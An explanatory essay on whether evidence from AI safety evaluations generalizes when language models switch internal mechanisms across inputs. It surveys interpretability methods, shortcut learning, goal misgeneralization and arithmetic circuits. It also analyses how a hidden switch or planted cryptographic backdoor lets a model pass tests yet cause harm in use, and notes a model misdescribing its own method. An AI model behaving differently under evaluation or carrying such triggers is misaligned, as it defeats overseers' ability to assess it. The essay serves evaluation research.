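# When a model uses different mechanisms on different inputs, does safety evidence generalize?

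## Mechanisms, input regions and kinds of safety evidence

Safety evaluation gathers evidence, usually before release, about whether an AI model will cause harm in use. Most of it now concerns language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. Evaluators can't try every input a model will receive, so they examine it on some inputs and draw conclusions about the rest. These conclusions can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, because inputs that look alike to a person may trigger different computations inside the network. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, warns that findings about a model's internals do not certify its overall safety. It adds that a single result on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or on monitoring does not automatically transfer to settings with different tools or incentives.

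### The basic terms

A mechanism is the internal computation by which a model turns a given input into its output. For example, given the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model could find the position of the clause containing "pie" and retrieve the name at that position. This is a positional mechanism, and earlier research on lists of two or three clauses had found strong evidence for it. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of 20 clauses. Position alone controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and two other mechanisms compensated. One uses the word in the question (pie) to find its partner (Ann), and the other follows a pointer straight to the answer word. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

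An input region is a set of inputs that share a feature, such as topic, length, difficulty or setting. For example, questions about the middle of a long list form an input region. A mechanism switch occurs when a model uses a different mechanism to produce its output on one set of inputs than on another, as when the question moves from the last clause to the tenth. The switch in this example is gradual because the mechanisms mix.

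Behavioural evidence comes from testing what a model outputs or does, for instance finding that it refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests. Mechanistic evidence comes from measuring or altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gathered mechanistic evidence in their main experiment by copying activations from one prompt into the model's run on another and checking which name or object the model output.

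A circuit is a small part of a model's network that researchers claim carries out a particular task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of studying models' internals, includes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary". A circuit for this task would be the few components that select "Mary". Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a model's activity to see what depends on it. For example, researchers could silence those components and check whether "Mary" still appears. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. If the full model completes 100 such sentences correctly and the circuit alone completes 80, faithfulness on those sentences is 80% by a simple count. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property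 from a model's activations, such as whether the model is about to refuse.

These tools support different conclusions, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) spells out for refusal. A probe that predicts refusals from one layer of the network shows that refusal can be decoded there, but not that the layer computes it. As *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out, a probe can succeed on activity that plays no causal role. An intervention such as ablation shows that changing activity in that layer changes refusals "under tested conditions", but not whether the model has another refusal mechanism, or whether the one tested still controls refusals under a new jailbreak. Even an exact finding that a certain change in activations would have produced a refusal on one prompt does not extend to other prompts without some account of the model's structure.

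### A toy model with two rules

A hypothetical assistant either refuses or complies with each request. A request is harmful or harmless, may contain a word from a list of suspicious words, and arrives either in a chat or in the middle of a longer task. Under rule A, the assistant refuses exactly the harmful requests. Under rule B, it refuses exactly the requests that contain a listed word. The assistant computes an internal variable z(x) from the input x and uses rule A when z is 0 and rule B when z is 1, so its output is f(x) = g(x, z(x)). In this example, z is 0 in chats and 1 in longer tasks.

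Suppose that in the evaluators' test set every harmful request happens to contain a listed word and no harmless one does. They run the tests in both settings and find no errors, a result that four different models would have produced.

| Request | Setting | Always A | Always B | A in chat, B in tasks | B in chat, A in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, listed word (tested) | Both | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
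| Harmless, no listed word (tested) | Both | Comply | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| Harmful, no listed word | Chat | Refuse | Comply | Refuse | Comply |
| Harmful, no listed word | Task | Refuse | Comply | Comply | Refuse |
| Harmless, listed word | Chat | Comply | Refuse | Comply | Refuse |
| Harmless, listed word | Task | Comply | Refuse | Refuse | Comply |

With enough samples, the evaluators can conclude from the record that the model handles requests like the tested ones correctly in both settings. They cannot conclude that it refuses harmful requests in general, because three of the four candidates comply with some of them. If the evaluators try a harmful request without a listed word in a chat and the model refuses, they can rule out "always B" and "B in chat, A in tasks", but the two remaining candidates behave identically in every possible chat. The evaluators can tell these two apart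 only by sending a request on which the rules give different results during a longer task, and they have no particular reason to do that if they don't know about z.

Ablation could do better here, at least if the network stores "harmful" and "listed word" in separate places. If evaluators erase "harmful" on the original test inputs, refusals stop where the model uses rule A and continue where it uses rule B. This distinguishes the rules without inputs on which their outputs differ, though an evaluator who ran the experiment only in chats would still miss the switch. A probe provides weaker evidence, because harmfulness and listed words coincide throughout the test set and a probe trained there to detect harmfulness may have learned to detect the words.

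*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general form of the same model. There z equals 1 on at most a small share ε of test inputs and on at least a larger share δ of inputs in use, and the model's outputs match those of a safe model whenever z is 0. The expected harm in use is pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀, where p is the share of inputs in use with z = 1, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the average harm when z is 1 and 0. As an invented example, suppose the harm rate is 50% when z is 1 and 1% when z is 0, and z is 1 for one in a thousand test inputs but one in five inputs in use. The overall harm rate would then be about 1% in testing and about 11% in use.

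One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows constantly. The example illustrates the arithmetic fairly well, but it does not require two mechanisms, because a car with a single vision system that performs badly on snowy roads would give the same figures. We can write any function as g(x, z(x)) by letting z label a region, so the formula shows where the failures occur but not whether the computation changed there.

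### One mechanism that fails, and two that agree or disagree

Suppose first that the assistant uses rule B everywhere. This single mechanism stops being correct on new inputs, but anyone who knows the rule can predict where it will fail and where it will succeed. For example, applying the rule to a harmful request without a listed word gives "comply", which is wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a puzzle in which a child sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning both matched or both mismatched. A child who judges each pair and then compares the judgements should be able to solve the puzzle with arrows as well as shapes. The paper also cites work on language models in which locating the variables of an algorithm helped to predict behaviour on variants of a task, such as a question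 about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

Two different mechanisms can give the same output on every input. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to work out whether "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" is true, where each o is a simple true-or-false comparison. The formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)" has the same value for all eight combinations, so testing outputs cannot show which formula the network computes. They found an internal variable for "o₁ and o₂" and concluded that the network computes the first formula. If two mechanisms agree on every input, behavioural evidence holds whichever one is running, but mechanistic evidence can still mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) observes that intervention methods tend to miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. When an experimenter switches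 off one cause, another still produces the output, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the first does nothing.

The toy assistant that uses rule A in chats and rule B in tasks has two mechanisms with different outputs. Someone who fully understands only rule A will predict the outputs correctly in chats but get some wrong in tasks. Someone who fully understands both rules still has two candidate outputs wherever the rules disagree, and to predict the failure must also know the trigger, which is the input feature that sets z. The easier prediction about rule B assumed that rule B would still be running on the new input. Studying a rule in one region, however closely, does not test that assumption.

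Whether something counts as one mechanism or two depends partly on how much of it researchers have described. Rule A, rule B and the switch form one larger mechanism, and someone who understood all of it could predict its failures as easily as those of rule B alone. In practice, researchers usually describe only the part that was active on their own prompts.

### Causal abstraction and the range of an explanation

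Causal abstraction is the most developed account of what it means to know a model's mechanism. On this account, a network implements a simpler algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the algorithm. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result, and then adds the third. The stored value should be 4 on the input 1, 3, 5 and 9 on the input 4, 5, 6. To test this, researchers run the network on 1, 3, 5 but replace the activity where the sum is supposedly stored with the activity from 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the output expected from the algorithm. A network can have perfect outputs and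 a poor score, which means it computes the right answers in some other way.

The score from a swap test describes only the inputs used in the swaps. In the logic network, Li and colleagues found a place whose activity seemed to represent the final answer in about 78% of swaps. The successes had a pattern. Whenever "o₁ and o₂" is false, the whole formula reduces to o₃, so a place that tracks only o₃ looks as if it holds the complete answer. With each o true half the time, this covers three quarters of all inputs. A researcher who sampled only from those inputs would have had an almost perfect score for a wrong explanation.

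The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* illustrates the difficulty with a simple model. The model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. An intermediate variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output copies X₃, so X₂ has no influence on the output. If only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) are considered, an incorrect explanation in which X₂ sets X₃ and X₃ sets the output still matches the model under every permitted intervention on X₃. For example, when X₃ is forced to 1 on input (0,0), both the model and the explanation give 1. On input (1,0), however, the explanation predicts 0 and the model outputs 1. Changing X₂ alone would have exposed the mistake, but doing so creates an input that the restriction excludes.

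One objection is that the explanation is valid on (0,0) and (1,1), where it always agrees with the model, and that nobody claimed it held elsewhere. The author replies that people study mechanisms to learn how a model computes its outputs, and then use that knowledge on inputs they have not tried. On this view, an explanation that credits the wrong input is already wrong about how the model works, and the false prediction on (1,0) only reveals the error. When a reader suggested adding the condition "X₁ = X₂" to the explanation, the author agreed that this would make its predictions correct, but denied that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism, even on inputs that meet the condition.

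The reader's condition is more useful for safety than the paper allows, because an evaluator mostly needs predictions, and a stated range at least tells users when to stop relying on them. But someone then has to check that the inputs in use satisfy the condition, and an explanation built on the wrong variable doesn't indicate what would break it. The paper's discussion also describes a more general construction. For any explanation that holds on n inputs, there is another model that matches the original on all n and violates the explanation on input n + 1. The toy model is an example when z is set to 1 on the last input. This result is unsurprising, as the paper says, because ruling out such models requires assumptions about how networks behave beyond the n inputs, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't provide them.

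The definition also doesn't limit how complicated the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a limit, researchers can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task using untrained language models with random weights. Most work in the field therefore allows only linear mappings, which is an assumption about how networks store information.

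Some researchers have started to state which inputs an explanation covers. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied GPT-2 small after fine-tuning it to add three numbers. No single order of addition described its middle layers well; the same layer held different partial results for different inputs. Their method assigns each input to one of several simple algorithms, or to none if none fits. The more inputs they required the algorithms to cover, the less accurately the algorithms predicted the model's output when internal activations were swapped between inputs.

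## Why a trained model has more than one way to do a task

The GPT-2 network that added three numbers in different orders learned from the totals alone, and every order of addition gives the same total. Most training likewise measures only outputs. A training program runs the network on examples and adjusts it to reduce the average error L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the output on example i, yᵢ is the desired output and ℓ is the size of the error. Two rules that give the same outputs on all n examples therefore have the same L, even if they differ on other inputs. Which rule the network learns then depends on other things, such as its architecture, its random starting values and how quickly it can learn each rule.

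### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a "shortcut" as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. More test pictures with the original layout would never have revealed the problem. The choice of rule depended partly on the architecture, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, could not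 have taken this shortcut.

The network seems to have kept using the same mechanism, a position rule, on the new pictures, since such a rule should score 50% when position is uninformative. But a network that switched to some useless rule on the new pictures would also score about 50%, so the score alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A stricter test would put every star where the moons used to be. A network that still used position would then get almost every picture wrong, which is a much more specific prediction than chance accuracy.

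### Two agents with misplaced goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. Its best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "move right" earned the same rewards. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level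 was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The CoinRun agent probably didn't switch mechanisms when the coin moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) examined the agent's internal state and found signs that it does not represent the coin at all, in which case it had no coin-seeking mechanism to switch to.

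Even within one training run, different parts of a system can learn different rules. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's learning. They built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. In training, nothing lay beyond the wall, so this difference had no effect on reward.

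A maze-solving agent from the same research is a better candidate for a switch. It had learned to reach cheese that was always within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese split from the route to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers could predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese. The agent's choice therefore depended partly on the maze.

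Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one had internal machinery for its intended goal. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing point in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. It is less clear whether the agent turns this machinery on and off. Perhaps the cheese and the corner both influence the agent in every maze, and the cheese's influence weakens with distance. Either way, someone who tested only mazes with the cheese close to the dividing point would overestimate how often the agent goes for the cheese.

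### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful test case because every problem has one right answer, which a general method can find. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built a replacement model out of features, which are patterns of activity that people can often label, and mapped which features drove which others. They tested such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

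To add 36 and 59, Claude uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of the numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which works like one entry in a memorized addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Claude then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked Claude how it got its answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which did not match what they had found inside it.

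The two paths are parts of one computation, because neither could find the answer alone. The same paper has an example where two complete methods seem to overlap. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". A shortcut to "Austin" operated alongside this two-step route. Training on correct answers does little to remove either route when both lead to the same answer.

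In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found an even more fragmented mechanism in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and three other models. They located a circuit for arithmetic with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, measured on problems the model answers correctly. In the circuit's middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers. Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and the researchers matched 91% of the most important ones to such patterns. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score of 158. Other neurons raise the scores of other overlapping sets of numbers, and 158 gets the highest score because it belongs to many of these sets. The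 researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

To test the idea, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. It didn't fall further partly because the remaining heuristics still supported the right answer. On this account, each problem uses its own selection of heuristics, which changes a little whenever the numbers do. These changes limit what evaluators can learn from a few problems, though it would be odd to call each one a mechanism switch.

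Evaluators who know which heuristics a model has also can't tell from them which answers will be wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that more heuristics applied to the wrong ones, though they had expected fewer. The wrong ones differed in that the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Evaluators who checked only whether enough known heuristics applied to a new problem would therefore have been reassured about problems the model got wrong.

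### From short sums to long ones

The models in that study read each number up to some limit as a single token, a chunk of text processed as one unit. Longer numbers need several tokens, which might require a different computation. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, looked for such a change in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They divided addition problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. They then studied the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For each class, they took 1,000 pairs of problems and copied the activity of one head at a time from one problem into the other. They used this to measure how much each head contributed to the right answer, which gave them a profile of the important heads for each class.

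The profiles formed three groups: problems with operands of equal length, problems where one operand has a single digit, and the rest. Profiles were broadly similar within a group but very different between groups. Sun and colleagues call the jumps between groups "algorithmic phase transitions" and conclude that the model uses substantially different computations on closely related tasks, "i.e. four-digit versus eight-digit addition". The circuit for single-digit sums was unlike any other, and the researchers suspect that it retrieves memorized answers.

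The model's accuracy fell as the operands got longer, and different heads mattered for larger problems than for 3 + 4. If evaluators tested it only on short sums, they would find high accuracy, trace the important heads, and report that the model can add and that these heads do the adding. Both claims would be wrong for long sums.

The evidence that the algorithm changes is weaker than the evidence that the heads change. The paper's main example compares sums of two four-digit numbers with sums of two eight-digit numbers, but both belong to the equal-length group, where the profiles were broadly similar, so the grouping only weakly supports this example. The grouping better supports a contrast between numbers of equal length, as in 4,312 + 2,951, and numbers of unequal length, as in 43,129,517 + 6. The experiment also compared only attention heads. Nikankin and colleagues found in their models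 that a few heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where other layers, called MLPs, produce the answer. If Gemma works similarly, different heads may be fetching digits from different places for the same later computation. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence on the number of digits as preliminary.

A model can also fail on harder sums without any change of mechanism. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write answers one digit at a time from left to right. The first digit of 147 + 255 depends on whether the tens column sends a carry. The paper proposes that the models predict this carry from the tens digits alone, which here are 4 and 5. These add up to 9, so the tens column sends a carry only if it receives one from the units column. It does receive one, since 7 + 5 = 12, but the models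 don't use the units digits when writing the first digit, so they have no basis for choosing between 3 and 4.

This rule works well for two numbers because it can fail only when the next column adds up to exactly 9. If all digits are equally likely, that happens in 10 of 100 digit pairs, and guessing correctly in half of those cases gives 95% accuracy on the first digit. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. The paper predicts 97.4%, but that figure treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, although there are ten ways to make 9 and only one to make 18. The pattern of errors is stronger evidence that the models use this rule than the match in accuracy. Both models did well when the next column determined whether there was a carry and struggled when it added up to 9, whether or not a carry followed.

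With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and by the same calculation, the next column is ambiguous about 30% of the time. The models' accuracy dropped steeply when the researchers added more numbers, as the rule predicts. As with rule B in the toy model, evaluators who knew the rule could have calculated this drop in advance. If Sun and colleagues are right, evaluators could not calculate Gemma-2-2b's accuracy on long sums from its short ones.

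Accuracy alone cannot show which of these explanations applies. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested frontier reasoning models and found that the accuracy of GPT models rises and falls periodically with the length of the numbers. It traced these errors to misaligned tokens. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy generally decreases with length, but that for a given length it does not fall steadily as the chain of carries grows. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that longer numbers test both a model's ability to represent the number and its ability to apply the addition procedure to it. A model could use the same procedure on longer numbers and still give wrong answers because it misread the digits.

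### Memorized and general solutions in competition

Small networks let researchers watch mechanisms compete during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, to continue sequences of ten symbols. They generated each sequence from a table of probabilities for how often each symbol follows each other symbol. They drew K tables at random before training and used only those.

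A network can solve this task in two main ways. It can find earlier appearances of the current symbol in the sequence and count what came next, which works for any table. Or it can memorize all K tables, recognise which one generated the sequence, and predict from that. In the long run, training favours memorizing, which requires less of the sequence and gives a lower error on the training tables but fails on new ones.

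The networks memorized when there were fewer than about 94 tables and abruptly learned to count when there were more. The researchers trained 64 networks from different random seeds at 94 tables; some learned to count early, and others still had not after 50,000 steps. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 tables, networks that had learned to count switched to memorizing if training went on long enough. The researchers estimate that above 7,000 tables, networks would keep counting indefinitely, apparently because they can no longer store and retrieve the tables reliably.

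Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold at 94 as the result of a race between two subcircuits, a and b. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture, π ≈ ϑπₐ + (1 − ϑ)π_b, where πₐ and π_b are the subcircuits' predictions and ϑ is the weight on the first. If a predicts better early on, training raises ϑ, which makes updates to a larger and updates to b smaller. An early lead therefore tends to grow, even if b would have been better in the end. To test this, they slowed learning in the counting circuit alone, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorizing by giving the network the identity of the table in use, the threshold rose about tenfold.

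The two solutions used different mechanisms. The counting networks matched the current symbol to its earlier appearances, while the memorizing networks averaged information over the whole sequence to identify the table. When the researchers copied this average from a run on a table B sequence into a run on a table A sequence, the memorizing network predicted according to table B.

For safety evidence, the experiment mainly shows that test results from one training run, or from one point in a run, may not apply to another. It does not show a finished network changing mechanism from one input to the next. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to describing how both solutions can influence a single model. In one of its tasks, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. A memorizing predictor compares the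 draws with the urns used in training, and a general predictor counts the colours. In this task and two others, a weighted average of the two predictors almost perfectly matched the networks' predictions throughout training.

A test on urns from training could easily miss that a model mixes a memorizing predictor with a general one. After many draws from such an urn, the two give nearly the same answer, because the memorizing predictor has identified the urn and the general predictor has enough draws to estimate its contents. Evaluators would therefore see little difference between a model that gives the memorizing predictor 90% of the weight and one that gives it 10%. The difference would show up on a new urn, where the memorizing predictor settles on the closest urn from training while the general one still converges on the new urn's actual contents.

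### When one general mechanism is cheaper

Networks can learn the general solution even when memorizing gives a lower training error. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. A memorizing network has to store every urn, so its solution becomes more complex as urns are added, while a rule for counting colours does not. Networks tend to learn simpler solutions, and with enough variety in the training data this tendency can outweigh a small difference in error. Large language models train on extremely varied text, which is a reason to expect them to reuse general mechanisms more than the toy examples suggest.

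Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses some of its arithmetic features in different kinds of text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in astronomical tables, where the model had to predict the end time of a measurement, and in a column of rising costs. It also helped to complete an academic citation. The journal *Polymer* published volume 36 in 1995, and the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Evidence about this feature from plain sums therefore applied to a citation, which doesn't look like arithmetic.

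Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. On sentences like the Mary-and-John example, some attention heads lost their role during training and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. This is a further reason for caution about Gemma's sums, because a model can change the heads it uses without changing its method. But Tigges and colleagues varied the model and kept the type of sentence fixed, so their result gives little evidence about whether one model keeps its method when the inputs change.

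Evaluators would still need to know what triggers a shared mechanism. Before Claude can add 36 to 1959, it has to recognise that the citation requires addition and find the two numbers, one of which does not appear in the text. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how Claude does this across such different texts.

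## What a clean record of test behaviour can show

Evaluators who don't know what triggers a mechanism can still put an upper bound on how often the model fails. Suppose a model fails on a share r of a set of inputs, and evaluators test it on n inputs drawn at random from that set. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is about 3, because ln 20 ≈ 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such test runs would include a failure, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate after a run with no failures. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%.

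If the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the bound is the same however the model works, whether it has one mechanism or fifty. A mechanism that is active on a fifth of inputs in use would be active in about 200 of the 1,000 tests. Switching between mechanisms becomes a problem for this inference when the tests come from a different distribution.

### A switch that tests rarely reach

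Srivastava's formula for the risk in use, pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀, shows how far a clean record can mislead. Suppose the hidden variable z is 1 for one in 10,000 test inputs (ε = 0.0001) but for one in five inputs in use (p = δ = 0.2). Suppose also that the model always causes harm when z is 1 (ℓ₁ = 1) and never when z is 0 (ℓ₀ = 0). The risk in use is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 20%.

An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of never encountering the switch, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. The record is then clean, and the usual upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. This bound is correct for the test distribution, where the true failure rate is 0.01%, but the risk in use is 67 times the bound.

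A better statistical method could not fix this. Srivastava considers an evaluator who must estimate the risk in use of a model that is either safe or has the switch. For any method, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where m is the number of tests and L is the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, which is 1 in the example. The factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is the chance that no test triggers the switch. In that case, both models give the same outputs, so the evaluator must report the same estimate for both, although their true risks differ by δL. In the example, this bound is (0.2/4) × 0.90, or about 4.5 percentage points.

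The 4 in this formula is more cautious than necessary. If two possible true values are 20 points apart, any single estimate is off by at least 10 points on average across the two. Multiplying by the 90% chance of a clean run gives a minimum average error of about 9 points. An evaluator who ignored the tests and always reported 10% would be off by exactly 10 points in either case, so the 1,000 tests add almost nothing to this decision.

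An evaluator who accepts a chance η of missing the switch in every test needs to run about ln(1/η)/ε tests. For η = 5%, this is the 3/n rule solved for n. With ε = 0.0001, it gives ln(20)/0.0001, or about 30,000 tests.

| Tests | 95% bound after a clean run | Chance that no test meets the switch | Srivastava's minimum error | Actual risk in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% | 4.5 points | 20% |
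| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% | 1.8 points | 20% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.25 points | 20% |

Evaluators can trigger the switch once in testing and still not know how large the risk is. One failure in 30,000 tests is a failure rate of 0.003%, which many evaluators would consider excellent. The minimum error in the table falls only because the evaluator in the theorem is considering just two candidate models, so a single failure identifies the unsafe one and its 20% risk. To estimate the risk, real evaluators would have to work out what was unusual about the failing input and then find out how often users send inputs like it.

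### Choosing tests instead of sampling them

Red teamers, who deliberately try to make a model fail, choose each prompt in light of the previous answers rather than sampling at random. The toy assistant uses rule A in chats and rule B in longer tasks, so a red teamer who suspects that the setting matters can expose the switch with one well-chosen request. The figure of 30,000 tests applies only to evaluators who cannot guess the trigger.

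Srivastava also proves a bound for evaluators who choose adaptively, (εL/4)(1 − mε), but it is only about 0.002 percentage points in the example. The proof uses a random function to scatter the trigger over all possible inputs, so every query has the same chance ε of hitting it, whatever the evaluator chooses. Inputs in use also have an average chance of only ε of hitting it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a switch can be triggered often in use and still escape an adaptive search.

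Srivastava needs cryptography for that. Each input has two parts, and the switch turns on when a secret function of one part equals the other. Whoever supplies the inputs during deployment has a key for making matching pairs, but the evaluator has no practical way to make such a pair. This describes a backdoor that someone planted and later uses on purpose. Ordinary training has no obvious counterpart to the key, and an evaluator can try triggers such as a long task or an unusual topic.

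Evaluators who search adaptively cannot use the 3/n bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, has run only one trial. The strength of the evidence from a failed attack campaign depends on how often such campaigns succeed against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. In Kaur's invented example, the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so failure is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one.

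Kaur therefore recommends trying the procedure on a reference model that is known to have the problem. This is sensible, but when the problem is a hidden switch, the reference model needs the right kind of switch. Tests that reliably catch models whose switch is triggered by a crude word list may never include a longer task, so they could miss a switch triggered by task length.

### Samples from real use

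The evaluator in the example needs 30,000 tests because the test inputs come from the wrong distribution. With inputs from actual use, 14 tests would be enough for a 95% chance of encountering the switch, since the chance of missing it in all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or just under 5%.

Srivastava also considers an evaluator who has such inputs and a probe that reads z from the model's activations. Suppose the probe fires on 90% of inputs where z is 1 and wrongly fires on 10% of the others. If it fires on 26% of inputs when the model is in use, the evaluator can correct for the probe's mistakes: p = (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.2. This works as long as the probe's error rates are the same in use as where the evaluator measured them.

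The paper's second correction, for the average harm under each mechanism, does not work in general. If z is 1 for 10% of inputs, the same probe is 90% accurate for both values of z, and the true values are ℓ₁ = 1 and ℓ₀ = 0, the formula gives 0.56 for ℓ₁. The derivation leaves out how often the probe fires. Weighting the two measured averages by how often the probe does and doesn't fire gives the correct value of 1. The paper's estimate of how many samples are enough relies on the faulty correction, so evaluators shouldn't use it as it stands.

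If evaluators can also observe the harm on each sampled input, they can average it and don't need the probe. The probe is more useful when they have plenty of inputs but judging the outputs takes a lot of work. They can then run the probe on all the inputs to estimate p, and carefully judge a smaller number of outputs.

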